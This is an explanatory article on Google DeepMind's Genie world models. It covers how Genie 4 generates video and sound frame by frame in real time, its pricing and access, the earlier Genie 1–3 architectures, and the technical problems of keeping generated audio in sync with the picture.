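# Genie 4: Google DeepMind's real-time world model with native audio

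## What Genie 4 is, how it works in outline, and who can use it

Genie 4 is an AI system from Google DeepMind that generates a world, with video and sound, as a user moves through it. The user starts with a written description, an image or both, then steers with the keyboard. They can also type instructions to change the weather, add a character or start an event without stopping the world. A session lasts a minute or two.

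Google DeepMind's page *Genie 4* includes nearly twenty of the descriptions used for its demonstrations. One of the shortest is for a crowned crane walking across snow at dusk, in the colours of a nature documentary. Others run to several paragraphs. Many have two parts, headed "Environment" and "Character". The character need not be alive; one is an empty rowboat among water lilies, and another is a watermelon on a stone plinth. A few descriptions contain requests that hint at what went wrong in earlier attempts. For example, one for a river scene specifies exactly two axolotls and ends with a request not to mix species or add legs.

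Project Genie, the website where Google lets subscribers try its world models, takes the user through similar choices. According to 9to5Google, when the site opened in January 2026 with the previous model, Genie 3, users described the world, chose a character, a way of getting around (walking, riding, flying or driving) and a first-person or third-person view, and then checked a preview image before entering. Genie 4 adds sound, such as footsteps, crowd noise and characters talking. Google calls this native audio, meaning that the same system generates the sound and the image together. Users can also type instructions once the world is running. Google calls these "live prompts" and advises keeping them simple.

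### A world model, frame by frame

Genie 4 is a world model. Google's *Project Genie*, a blog post from January 2026, defines a world model as a system that simulates how an environment develops and how actions change it. A world model of chess is easy to write by hand because the rules determine the position after each move. Nobody can write out such rules for a wet street or a crowded station platform, so developers train a neural network on large amounts of recorded video until it predicts well what comes next.

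In its general form, with sound included, one step of a world model looks like this:

$$(x_{t+1},\, s_{t+1}) \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t},\; s_{\le t},\; a_{\le t},\; c_t)$$

Here $x$ is a frame, or one still picture, and $s$ is the short piece of sound that goes with it. The letter $a$ is what the user did, such as holding down the forward key, and $c_t$ is the text in force at moment $t$, made up of the opening description and any live prompts since. On the right, $p_\theta$ is a probability distribution over all possible next pictures and sounds, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers the network learned in training. The tilde means that the system draws one sample from that distribution.

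In the example of the crane on the snow, many next frames are plausible given the last few seconds of video and a press of the left key. The bird may lift a foot, turn its head or blink. A network that had to output a single best guess would tend to average these possibilities into a blur, whereas sampling picks one of them. The system then adds the chosen frame and its sound to the past, takes in the latest key press and repeats the step. If the user types that a blizzard begins, only $c$ changes. The earlier frames stay the same, so the snowfall has to develop from the scene they show.

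Engineers call this procedure autoregressive, or frame-by-frame, generation. The system makes each new piece of output from the pieces it has already made, without access to later ones, so the user can interrupt at any moment. However, a small mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, so a jacket button that shifts slightly may go on shifting. This gradual change in things that should have stayed the same is usually called drift.

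The formula describes the whole class, and Google's model page gives no more exact one for Genie 4, but some detail has come out through the developer release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), draws on Google's material and trade coverage to report that Genie 4 generates frame by frame over a rolling window. In the formula, that would replace "everything up to $t$" with "the most recent stretch up to $t$". Frames that have left the window no longer directly affect new ones. The report does not give the window's length. Genie 3 seems to have worked on the same principle, judging from Google's statement about its "auto-regressive generation" in PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

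A video generator has no $a$ in its formula, $p(x_{1:T} \mid c)$, where $x_{1:T}$ means all the frames from first to last. It turns a description into a finished clip, and it may work on the beginning and end of the clip together. Google's developer guide *Video generation in the Gemini API* lists "last-frame control" among the uses of its generator Veo 3.1. The user chooses the final frame, and Veo generates a clip that ends on it. This would not work in free exploration, where the last frame depends on keys that nobody has pressed yet. Users of Gemini Omni Flash, Google's other video generator, can edit a clip by conversation, replacing an object or changing the angle, but they cannot walk into the scene.

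Game engines, the software under most video games, also respond to the player's actions, but they keep an explicit record of each object. In an engine, the rowboat would have coordinates, a shape and perhaps a weight. Written rules would move it, and a separate program would draw it. If the player turned away, the record would stay in memory. According to 凤凰网, Genie 4 builds no lasting 3D objects. Its rowboat exists as pixels in recent frames and as words in the description, and whether the boat is still there when the user looks back depends on what the network predicts. The network may well hold some implicit representation of depth and position, but users of the finished product cannot inspect it. The advantage over an engine is that nobody has to model the boat, the lilies or the light beforehand. Besides drift, a drawback is that the user cannot re-enter the world once a session is over.

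### Forty-two milliseconds

A person who steers needs the next picture straight away. At 24 frames a second, the system has

$$\frac{1000\ \text{ms}}{24} \approx 41.7\ \text{ms}$$

to deliver each one, sound included. An ordinary video generator has no such deadline. Suppose it spends a minute on an eight-second clip. That clip has 192 frames, so the generator can afford about 312 milliseconds for each, and it can go over the whole clip several times before anyone watches. Genie 4 cannot take back a frame that the user has already seen.

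The deadline helps to explain the modest resolution. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) gives it as 720p, or 1,280 by 720 pixels in widescreen. PetaPixel noted in 2025 that Veo 3, which has no user waiting on every frame, could produce 4K video, with nine times as many pixels, but only in clips of under ten seconds.

Genie 4 runs at 24 frames a second, according to press coverage of the developer release by the Czech journalist Kárník (2026), in *To musíte vyzkoušet*, and by 凤凰网. Google's price list supports this figure. Google bills developers in tokens, the units in which its models take in and put out data, and counts 240 tokens for a frame and 5,760 for a second of video, which works out to 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced the previous model with the same resolution and frame rate.

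The 240 tokens billed per frame may indicate how the system generates frames quickly enough. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, so each token covers 3,840 of them, or more if some tokens encode sound. If the billing units match the network's output, the network would predict a short compressed code, which a second component would expand into a picture, rather than predict pixels one by one. Many image and video systems work this way. The match is a guess, though, because a company can set its billing units as it likes.

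Genie 4 produces a frame every 42 milliseconds but takes longer to react to a key press, which has to travel to Google's computers and enter the calculation for a coming frame before the resulting video is sent back. According to figures from Google's implementation guide, reported by the trade site Unite.AI and relayed by 凤凰网, the picture responds to a key in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds (5 to 12 frames) on a fast connection. A typed change takes one to two seconds (24 to 48 frames). Steering becomes noticeably jerky when the network's round trip exceeds 150 milliseconds. Google runs the service only from data centres in the United States, so users on other continents tend to face longer delays.

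### Release, access and price

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the model in *Genie 4* on 27 October. At first, only "trusted testers", people and organisations Google chose, could use it. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that Google planned to extend access in the following weeks to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its top consumer plan, and to "early access partners" among developers.

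On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that "eligible" Ultra subscribers could now use Genie 4 in Project Genie. Members of the cheaper Google AI Pro plan could join a waiting list, according to passages of the post that the Japanese site らぼまる reproduces in *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026). The same update added a public gallery and the Project Genie agent, an assistant that helps users work out their ideas. Genie 3 remains available in Project Genie.

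A day later, on 19 November, Google opened Genie 4 to developers, who can call it from their own programs through the Gemini API or try it in the browser in Google AI Studio. Access is apparently wider than Google planned in October, since the published quotas cover every paying tier of developer, not only chosen partners. The model page lists Project Genie, the API and AI Studio as the ways to use Genie 4.

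It is less clear which subscribers are "eligible". Schock (2026), in *Genie 4*, a German report on the subscriber launch, points out that Google's announcement named neither prices nor countries. In January, Google had limited Project Genie to Ultra subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over. Those conditions applied to Genie 3, and Google may have kept, changed or dropped them for Genie 4.

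Developers have a proper price list, which 凤凰网 sets out. Text and reference images going in cost $1.50 per million tokens, and text coming out costs $9. Video with stereo sound costs $17.50 per million tokens. At 5,760 tokens a second that makes

$$5{,}760 \times \frac{\$17.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.10 \text{ a second},$$

or $6.05 a minute. The API cuts a session off at 120 seconds, so the video in one session costs at most about $12.10. An hour of generated world, in thirty separate sessions, comes to roughly $363. That is a trifle for a film-maker trying out a scene. It matters a good deal more to anyone hoping to train an AI agent, which may need thousands of hours of practice.

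There is no free tier. The lowest paid tier allows developers two simultaneous sessions and 50 requests a day, the second allows five and 250, and the third allows ten and 1,000. Google's documentation warns that closing the browser tab or losing the connection does not immediately stop generation or billing. The developer's program has to send a command to complete or cancel the session.

Some restrictions rule out particular products. The picture is always 16:9 landscape, which is awkward for anything meant for an upright phone. Developers cannot change the frame rate. They also cannot feed in live video or sound, so a user cannot talk to a character by sending microphone audio directly to the model. Genie 4 cannot search the web while it runs.

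### What Google has and has not disclosed

Google describes Genie 4's design only in outline. On the model page, Google DeepMind states that the system builds on Google's general-purpose Gemini AI models. It says that Gemini Omni anchors the look and behaviour of the world, and that other Gemini models do the reasoning that helps keep events coherent. It also lists the system's weaknesses, which are drifting details, trouble with several independent characters, inexact copies of real places, garbled lettering and imperfect sound.

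The page mentions no technical paper or model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's training, tests and risks. It does not describe the model's architecture, size or training data. Readers therefore cannot tell from the page how much film, game footage or home video was used in training, or whether an impressive demonstration closely resembles something in the training data. Google calls Genie 4 its "most realistic and interactive world model yet", a comparison with its own earlier models, but the page gives no benchmark scores or other measurements to support the claim.

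The demonstrations are a weak substitute, because Google selected them and does not state how many attempts each one took. A clip of a convincing watermelon shows that Genie 4 can produce one, but not how often it does. Since 19 November, outsiders have been able to test this themselves, and a hundred one-minute trials of a single prompt cost about $605. Such trials can show how often the system fails, but they are much less useful for explaining why, which would require knowledge of its training and design.

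Google reports that it evaluated Genie 4 internally with the aim of preventing harmful or malicious content, and that the guardrails match its policies for other models. It says it released the model to trusted testers first to collect early feedback. Subscribers got access 22 days later. The model page does not list the categories of harm Google tested, how often forbidden content got through, or any changes that resulted from the testers' reports.

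Those details matter because real-time generation makes filtering harder. The operator of a video generator can inspect a whole clip before releasing it. Genie 4's frames reach the user within a fraction of a second, so any check on the picture must finish in that time or let some frames through. Checking the opening description is not enough, because a user can start with a harmless scene and turn it into a harmful one through a series of live prompts that each seem innocent. Characters may also speak lines that nobody wrote beforehand. Google does not say on the page whether it screens the prompts, the pictures, the speech or all of them.

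As a safeguard, all video and audio from Genie 4 carries SynthID, Google's digital watermark, which people cannot see or hear but software can detect. Marking both helps when someone reposts only the video or only the audio. Detecting the watermark is good evidence that a clip came from a Google system, but failing to detect it proves little, since the clip may come from another company's model or may have lost the watermark through editing. The model page gives no figures on how well the watermark survives compression or being filmed off a screen with a phone.

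## From Genie 1 to Genie 3

Google published much more about the first Genie than about its successors. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture, how the team collected the training data and most of the settings they used. Genie 1 is therefore the only model in the series whose workings outsiders can follow from input video to output image.

The project began in 2022 with a team at Google DeepMind that trained agents, AI systems that choose actions to reach a goal, in simulated environments. Jack Parker-Holder, who later co-led Genie 3, told a16z speedrun, a venture capital firm's newsletter, that the team lacked environments rich and varied enough to produce general agents (*Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*). The team decided to train a model that could generate them. Video was the obvious training data, but online video rarely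 includes the record of the player's button presses that earlier world models needed.

### Genie 1's three networks

The training material was video of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. Bruce and colleagues collected public internet videos whose titles contained both words related to such games and a term such as "speedrun" or "playthrough", and excluded titles with words like "movie" or "unboxing". That gave them 55 million clips of 16 seconds each, about 244,000 hours, but menus and streamers' faces spoiled many. The team rated 10,000 videos by hand, which took about ten hours, and trained a small classifier on the best and worst. The classifier picked out 6.8 million clips, or 30,000 hours, at 160 by 90 pixels and ten frames a second. A test model trained on this smaller set produced better video than one trained on all the clips.

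Genie 1 consists of three networks. The video tokenizer turns each frame into a short code. It works on squares of four by four pixels and represents each with one entry from a codebook of 1,024, which it learns in training. A decoder turns the entries back into a picture, and training adjusts both halves until the output resembles the input. The training totals reveal the length of the code. Bruce and colleagues used 942 billion tokens in 125,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 16 frames in each step:

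$$\frac{942 \times 10^9}{125{,}000 \times 512 \times 16} \approx 920 \text{ tokens per frame}$$

Each token is one of 1,024 entries and takes 10 bits, so a frame shrinks from 345,600 bits to about 9,200. The tokenizer also uses earlier frames, so a token can carry some information about motion. When the team tried a tokenizer that processed each frame separately, both the video quality and the player's control got worse.

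The second network, the latent action model, works out the controls. The third, the dynamics model, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of past frames and the actions. It holds 10.1 billion of Genie 1's 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. In training, the team hid between half and all of the tokens in the frames, and the network learned to fill them in. During play, it fills in each new frame over 25 rounds, and the tokenizer's decoder then draws it.

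All three networks use a more efficient form of the transformer, the design behind most language models. An ordinary transformer compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the video's length. Genie 1 alternates between comparing tokens within one frame and comparing tokens at the same position across frames. The computation for the most demanding part then grows only in proportion to the number of frames.

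### How the model finds a jump button

A latent action is a control that a model works out from video without any labels. Genie 1 learns its latent actions with an encoder and a decoder that see different things:

$$\tilde a_t = Q\big(E(x_{1:t},\, x_{t+1})\big), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = D(x_{1:t},\, \tilde a_{1:t})$$

The encoder $E$ takes the frames so far, $x_{1:t}$, and the next frame, $x_{t+1}$. The step $Q$ rounds the encoder's output to the nearest of eight codes, which gives the latent action $\tilde a_t$. The decoder $D$ takes only the past frames and the codes, and predicts the next frame. Training reduces the difference between this prediction, $\hat x_{t+1}$, and the real frame.

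Suppose a clip shows a small knight standing on the ground at the edge of a pit. In the next frame, a tenth of a second later, the knight is a few pixels higher. The decoder can use the past frames to predict the brick background and a beetle walking left at a steady speed, but those frames don't show whether the player was about to jump, run or wait. If its prediction is wrong, most of the error will be in the pixels around the knight.

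The encoder sees the next frame, but it can send the decoder only one of eight codes, or three bits. That is far too little to describe the whole frame, but enough to convey what the earlier frames didn't show, which is that the knight went up. If the encoder happens to send code 5 early in training for several frames in which a character rises, the decoder makes smaller errors by learning to draw a rise whenever it receives a 5. The encoder then does better by sending 5 for other rises too, including those of a frog or a plumber in different games. Over millions of clips, code 5 comes to work as a jump button without anyone labeling the jumps.

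After training, the team discards the encoder and decoder and keeps only the eight codes. The player supplies a starting picture and chooses a number from 0 to 7 for each new frame, without at first knowing what each number does. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. When they applied the same code five times in a row to four different starting scenes, they could recognise left, right, jump and "do nothing".

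A code may not match a button, because the method rewards whatever information best helps predict the next picture. In some clips, that could be the screen scrolling or an enemy arriving. Eight codes would also be too few for a game with many weapons and tools. The team found that using more codes helped the model but made it harder to play.

To measure control, Bruce and colleagues used a score based on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two pictures are more alike:

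$$\Delta_t \text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x_t) - \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat x'_t)$$

"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" tested how much the actions affected the generated video. It compared two continuations of a clip, one generated with the actions inferred from the clip, $\hat x_t$, and one with random actions, $\hat x'_t$. The score measured how much closer the first was to the real frame $x_t$, so it would be near zero if the actions made no difference. On the fourth frame, it was 1.91 for a version whose action model took raw pixels as input and 1.33 for one that took tokens. Compressing the frames into tokens had probably lost some of the small movements that distinguish one action from another.

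The team also tested the action model on CoinRun, a simple platform game used in AI research. They used the model to label each step in videos of expert play with a latent action, then trained a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, to imitate those labels. With as few as 200 expert samples that included the real button presses, they could translate latent actions into buttons. The resulting agent scored as well as one trained entirely on real button presses. This is good evidence that the latent actions correspond to real ones, though CoinRun is a 2D platformer and so similar to what the model had learned from.

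The same method worked on videos of robot arms. Bruce and colleagues trained a separate 2.5-billion-parameter model on these videos without using the recorded movements, and it learned codes for down, up and left. It also learned how a bag of crisps deforms when a gripper squeezes it.

The platform-game model could turn pictures unlike its training data, including photographs and hand-drawn sketches, into playable environments. It ran at about one frame a second, so generating one second of video at ten frames per second took about ten seconds. Its memory covered 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of game time. If a player ran past a ledge and came back two seconds later, the model would generate the ledge again without any memory of the original, and the two might not match. Google did not release the trained model or the training data.

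### Genie 2: three dimensions from one picture

Latent actions are useful when nobody recorded the controls. If a record exists, a developer doesn't need to infer the actions. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024), an outside reconstruction of Genie 1, includes a model for each case. GenieRedux infers the actions as the original did, while GenieRedux-G takes the real ones from an agent that plays the game, which removes the uncertainty of inference but rules out most internet video.

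Google's Genie 2, announced in December 2024, let players control its worlds with a keyboard and mouse. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) showed worlds in which W moved a character forward and the space bar made it jump, but they did not explain how the network came to connect those keys with its training videos. The task was also harder than Genie 1's because the worlds were now three-dimensional. If a user presses an arrow key in a picture of a robot in the woods, the model has to identify the robot as the thing that should move and leave the trees where they are.

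Genie 2 generated each world from a single image. In Google's demonstrations, the team wrote a description, generated an image from it with Imagen 3, and gave that image to Genie 2. The model could continue the scene in first person, from above at an angle, or as a driving scene. It was trained on a larger dataset that mixed 2D and 3D environments, according to Parker-Holder's interview with a16z speedrun. It could also produce smoke, reflections and water that nobody had programmed.

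Google described the method as "autoregressive latent diffusion". "Autoregressive" means that the model generates video frame by frame, and "latent" means that the main network works on compressed frames, as in Genie 1. Diffusion is new and replaces Genie 1's method of filling in tokens from a fixed codebook. The network starts the next frame as random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the earlier frames and the player's action.

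A network trained this way can become lazy about the action, because the past frames alone often predict the next one quite well. Google used a technique called classifier-free guidance to strengthen the controls. In its standard form, the network estimates the noise $\epsilon$ twice, once with the action $a$ and once without it ($\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(a) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

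With $w = 1$, this is the estimate with the action. A larger $w$ makes the key affect the picture more strongly. Google did not publish the value it used.

Parker-Holder and colleagues claimed that Genie 2 could generate consistent worlds for "up to a minute", but most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The following year, Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that the worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* calls the minute a theoretical limit and gives Genie 2's resolution as 360p.

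The published clips came from the full model, which was too slow for real-time play. Google also had a distilled version, a faster network trained to imitate the full one, which ran in real time but produced worse pictures. Nobody outside Google could judge how much worse, because there was "nothing we can play with", as the programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post on the day of the announcement.

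Willison (2024) compared Genie 2 with Oasis, an imitation of the block-building game Minecraft that the companies Decart and Etched had released a month earlier. In Oasis, a player who looked straight up at the sky and down again found a completely new landscape. Genie 2 could redraw at least some things after they had left the view, an advance on Genie 1's 1.6 seconds. It still generated unexpected events, and Google published a few outtakes, including one in which a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing and another in which a character on a snowboard starts doing parkour.

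### Genie 3: real time and changes by text

After Genie 2, Parker-Holder's group joined forces with Shlomi Fruchter, who had co-led the video generator Veo 2 and worked on GameNGen, a neural network that imitated the shooter *Doom* in real time. Their joint model, Genie 3, came out in August 2025. It ran at 720p and 24 frames a second, and users could start a world directly from text. Compared with Genie 1's 160 by 90 pixels at one frame a second, that is

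$$\frac{1{,}280 \times 720 \times 24}{160 \times 90 \times 1} = 1{,}536$$

times as many pixels every second, after about eighteen months. Some of the gain may be due to more hardware. Parker-Holder told heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview from May 2026, that the model runs on a cluster of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but not how many chips one user occupies.

The more such a system has to remember, the harder it is to run quickly. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that for every frame the model has to take account of the path so far, which keeps getting longer. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the relevant picture is 1,440 frames back, ninety times further than Genie 1 could reach, and the model has to find and use it many times a second. They reported visual memory of up to a minute and worlds that stayed largely consistent for several minutes.

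Google DeepMind also called this consistency "emergent". It says Genie 3 learned to keep objects such as a tree in place by predicting video, without explicitly storing the scene as some other methods do. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that records the colour and density at each point in space, and Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. Either can show the same tree from any side because the tree has a fixed place in the stored scene. Google DeepMind argues that working without a stored scene makes Genie 3's worlds more dynamic, since each frame can respond to the user and to the description.

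Google did not publish the architecture, parameter count or training data with the announcement, so outsiders cannot verify that the system uses no 3D model. They also cannot tell what improved its memory. The cause may be more data, a longer window of past frames, a larger network or some combination.

Genie 3 introduced live prompts, which Google then called "promptable world events". Engadget describes a demonstration in which the team made a herd of deer appear in front of a skier. The deer did not move very realistically, but Genie 3 added them to a scene already under way, which Genie 2 could not do. Text also made up for the controls, which were still mostly limited to movement. A user could make it rain or bring in a stranger, but the on-screen character could not necessarily pick up a cup.

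Genie 3 left several problems open. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed interactions between several independent characters, accurate depiction of real places, and text that was often legible only when the opening description included it. In the a16z speedrun interview, Parker-Holder added that motion tended to die down in busy scenes. This is easy to miss in a short clip because the picture may still look sharp. At launch, only a small group of academics and creators could try the model, and subscribers had to wait for Project Genie.

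### Starting from a real street

Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind told heise online that many users of Project Genie asked for New York or their home town. From a text description, the model can only produce a street that resembles what it has learned about the city. At its I/O developer conference in May 2026, Google connected Genie 3 to Street View, its archive of street-level photographs. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* puts the archive at more than 280 billion images from 110 countries.

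*Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) explains that the user taps a map pin, picks a place in the United States and describes a character. They can also choose a style. "Ocean World", for instance, puts the Golden Gate Bridge under the sea, and a black-and-white film style takes the Fort Worth Stockyards back to the 1920s. heise online's *Google's 3D world generator now creates real places from Street View* reports that the feature uses Maps Imagery Grounding, a tool Google introduced in April for anchoring AI images in Street View photographs.

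Grounding here means real photographs fix the starting point. Rivas and colleagues promise only that the "starting location" matches the imagery, and after that Genie generates the surroundings itself. A user who begins at a real crossroads and turns two corners may end up in a street that does not exist. This hardly matters to someone exploring for fun, but it would be a problem for an engineer who wanted to test a delivery robot on its actual route.

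The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* describes early experiments by Bilawal Sidhu, who used the model to drive a racing car down the Las Vegas Strip, steer a boat across a lake in Austin and walk through the White House. The results were uneven even near the starting point, with soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions.

With the same update, Google began opening Project Genie to eligible Ultra subscribers around the world, although the Street View locations were all in the United States. Genie 3 still had no ambient sound, and Parker-Holder told heise online that it also could not generate moving people or 4K resolution. Five months later, Genie 4 added sound and was meant to make human motion more natural.

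### The four models side by side

Resolution and speed have risen or held steady from one model to the next, but duration has not. Google announced Genie 3 with "a few minutes" of consistency, but limited its generations to 60 seconds when Project Genie opened. 凤凰网 reports that an update on 18 November 2026 raised the limit to three minutes and let users link several worlds.

Genie 4's duration is listed on Google DeepMind's model page as "around a minute". In *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) reported at launch that sessions had doubled from about one minute to two, which fits the API's 120-second limit. That doubling only makes sense relative to Project Genie's old cap, since the August 2025 announcement had already promised longer sessions. Subscribers can now spend longer in a Genie 3 world than in a Genie 4 world. Google has not explained why, but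 generating sound and more realistic motion may leave less computing power for long sessions.

| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| **Resolution** | 160 × 90 | 360p | 720p | 720p |
| **Speed** | About 1 frame a second | Full model slower than real time; distilled version in real time at lower quality | 24 frames a second | 24 frames a second |
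| **Duration claimed** | None given; memory of 16 frames | Up to a minute; most examples 10–20 seconds | A few minutes; Project Genie allowed 60 seconds at first, later three minutes | Around a minute; API limit of two minutes |
| **Sound** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Live prompts** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Access** | None | None | Selected testers, then Ultra subscribers | Selected testers, then Ultra subscribers and developers |

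## A saxophonist on a lake: sound and speech made with the picture

In one of Google's demonstrations of Genie 4, a man in a loose brown suit plays the saxophone on a small platform floating on a foggy lake. A reference image sets the first frame. The prompt, published on Google DeepMind's model page, specifies breathing, finger movements and gentle swaying, and a camera that glides over the water independently of the man and the platform. It also specifies a soundtrack of lake ambience, distant wind, moving water and "realistic saxophone sound", with no music except from instruments in the scene.

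That last condition makes the sound harder to get right. The saxophone's notes should start after the man breathes in and change when his fingers move. By contrast, a sample prompt on Google DeepMind's page for Veo, its video generator, includes a "mellow, soulful hip-hop beat" under a shot of two men talking. Nobody on screen is playing that beat, so it doesn't have to match anyone's hand movements.

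The free camera adds further requirements. In the open air, sound gets about 6 decibels quieter each time the distance doubles, so if the camera moves from 5 metres away from the man to 40, the saxophone should drop by about 18 decibels, while the water directly below the camera should stay equally loud. If the camera turns away from him, the tune should continue, and his fingers should match the notes when he comes back into view.

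Even the correct timing depends on how far the camera is from the saxophonist. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, or about 14 metres per frame. On a real lake, someone 40 metres away would hear each note 117 milliseconds after the fingers moved, nearly three frames late. Film editors usually leave out this delay, so a model trained on films may not reproduce it.

### What Google says about the sound

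Genie 4 can generate music as well as footsteps, crowd noise and speech, according to TechCrunch's launch report, which Slashdot excerpted in *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). Users can change the sound with live prompts.

Some of Google's prompts describe the sound in detail. The one for a dragon race lists wingbeats, high wind, a distant volcanic rumble and crackling embers, and the one for the two axolotls includes "muffled underwater acoustic resonance". But two prompts in the page's section on sound do not mention it. One describes a couple on a motorcycle at dawn, and the other a packed Japanese railway station in the 1980s. Genie 4 apparently inferred what an engine or a crowded platform should sound like, unless Google added instructions that the page does not show.

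Hang Qi, a research engineer who co-wrote the announcement, has reportedly said that one model predicts sound and picture jointly, and that Gemini helps where context matters. This is more specific than "native audio", which could also describe two closely linked models. It still leaves open how sound and picture influence each other inside the network.

### Why the two have to be linked

Suppose the saxophonist is equally likely to hold his note or change it in the next frame. One network draws his fingers and another produces the sound, and both have access to everything that has happened so far, but neither receives the other's choice for the new frame. They will disagree half the time. The fingers move while the note stays the same, or the note changes under still fingers. In the notation used earlier for a world model, with $h_t$ for the whole past, including the user's actions and the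 text, the two networks sample from

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t),$$

whereas a joint model samples from

$$p(x_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid h_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1}, h_t).$$

The only difference is the extra $x_{t+1}$ in the last term, which makes the sound depend on the new frame. The equation is a basic rule of probability and holds for any joint distribution. A system could therefore draw the frame first and then add a fitting sound, or do the reverse, and still generate the two jointly in the mathematical sense, as long as it doesn't choose each without regard to the other.

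Published video generators mostly produce sound and picture at once. Veo 3 is one example, though Genie 4's design may differ. According to Google's 2025 technical report, Veo 3 uses separate networks to compress the video and the audio into short codes. It then applies diffusion, the method Genie 2 used for pictures, to both codes together. The early steps can fix roughly when a door will slam, while the picture is still a blur. Later steps add detail to the door and the bang around that moment.

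Two models with downloadable weights show in more detail how the exchange can work. Ovi, which Character.AI released in 2025, has two transformers of the same design, one for video and one for sound. In every block of layers, each transformer draws information from the other through cross-attention. LTX-2, whose weights Lightricks released in January 2026, works similarly but uses 14 billion parameters for the picture and only 5 billion for the sound.

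Both need a way to match moments in the two streams. In Ovi, a five-second clip becomes 31 time steps of compressed video but 157 of compressed sound. Without correction, the network would treat step 31 of the sound, which comes about one second in, as simultaneous with the end of the video. Ovi therefore multiplies the sound's time positions by 31/157, or about 0.2, so that both streams use the same time scale.

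### Adding sound afterwards

The older method is to finish the video first and add the sound afterwards. Film studios employ Foley artists, who watch a scene and record footsteps and rustling clothes to fit it, and some AI systems do much the same. MMAudio, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2024, generates a soundtrack from a silent clip and an optional description. A separate network, trained to detect whether sound and picture match, gives it detailed information about when things happen in the clip.

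An advantage of this approach is that the sound model has access to the whole clip. If a hammer lands in frame 60, the model can place the sound of the blow exactly there. It can also use silent video from any source. If the video already shows a saxophonist's fingers moving, the model only has to generate a tune that fits.

Speech is harder to add to a silent clip because the person's mouth has already moved, and its shapes may not fit the line the user wants. Google DeepMind ran into this in 2024 with an experimental system that added soundtracks to generated video. The video model was not given the script, so the lip movements often did not match the words. A model that generates sound and picture together can draw the mouth to fit the line it is about to produce.

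In an explorable world, the video can't be finished before the sound is made. MMAudio's smallest version takes just over a second to produce eight seconds of sound, which is fast enough on average, but it needs all eight seconds of video first, so the sound would arrive after the user had walked on.

### Two thousand samples at a time

Digital sound consists of samples, measurements of the air pressure taken many times a second. The usual rate for video is 48,000 a second. Google's model page does not give Genie 4's rate, but at this one, each frame lasts

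$$\frac{48{,}000}{24} = 2{,}000 \text{ samples}.$$

The new samples have to join up with the previous 2,000. A saxophone playing the A below middle C vibrates 220 times a second, so one frame contains $220/24 \approx 9.17$ vibrations. If one frame's sound starts at the beginning of a vibration, the next frame's has to start about a sixth of the way through one. Otherwise the wave jumps, which is heard as a click. A bad join at every frame would produce 24 clicks a second, a buzz under the whole tune. A gap of one frame in a held note is also easy to hear, though viewers seldom notice a repeated video frame.

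Systems for generating sound usually predict compressed codes instead of individual samples, and a decoder turns the codes into a smooth wave. The codes may not line up with the video frames. EnCodec, a widely used compressor from Meta, produces 75 steps of code a second in its standard version, or 3.125 per frame at 24 frames a second, so the boundaries coincide only once every eight frames. A live system can use a compressor whose steps fit the frame rate, or it can generate a little sound ahead and store it. Stored sound protects against brief network interruptions, but it will be wrong if the user does something unexpected before it plays.

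Genie 4 has no access to what comes later, which is a problem for the content as well as the joins. Many sounds have visible preparations. The saxophonist breathes in before a phrase, and a speaker's lips close before the "b" in "boat". An ordinary video generator can go back and adjust the breath to suit the note. Genie 4 has already shown the breath, so it has to produce a note soon afterwards or the sound won't match the picture.

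Sound can drift just as the picture can. If the saxophone's pitch slipped by a hundredth of a semitone every second, nobody would hear it happen, but after a minute the instrument would be more than half a semitone out of tune. A character's voice could also gradually age or change accent.

### How far out of step is noticeable?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for broadcasting, published thresholds for timing mismatches between sound and picture in its 1998 recommendation BT.1359. In the tests behind it, viewers began to notice a mismatch when the sound came about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late, and to find it unacceptable at about 90 milliseconds early or 185 late. People tolerate late sound better, probably because they are used to seeing distant events before hearing them.

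| Mismatch at 24 frames a second | Sound early | Sound late |
|---|---|---|
| **1 frame (42 ms)** | Just below the threshold for noticing | Not noticeable |
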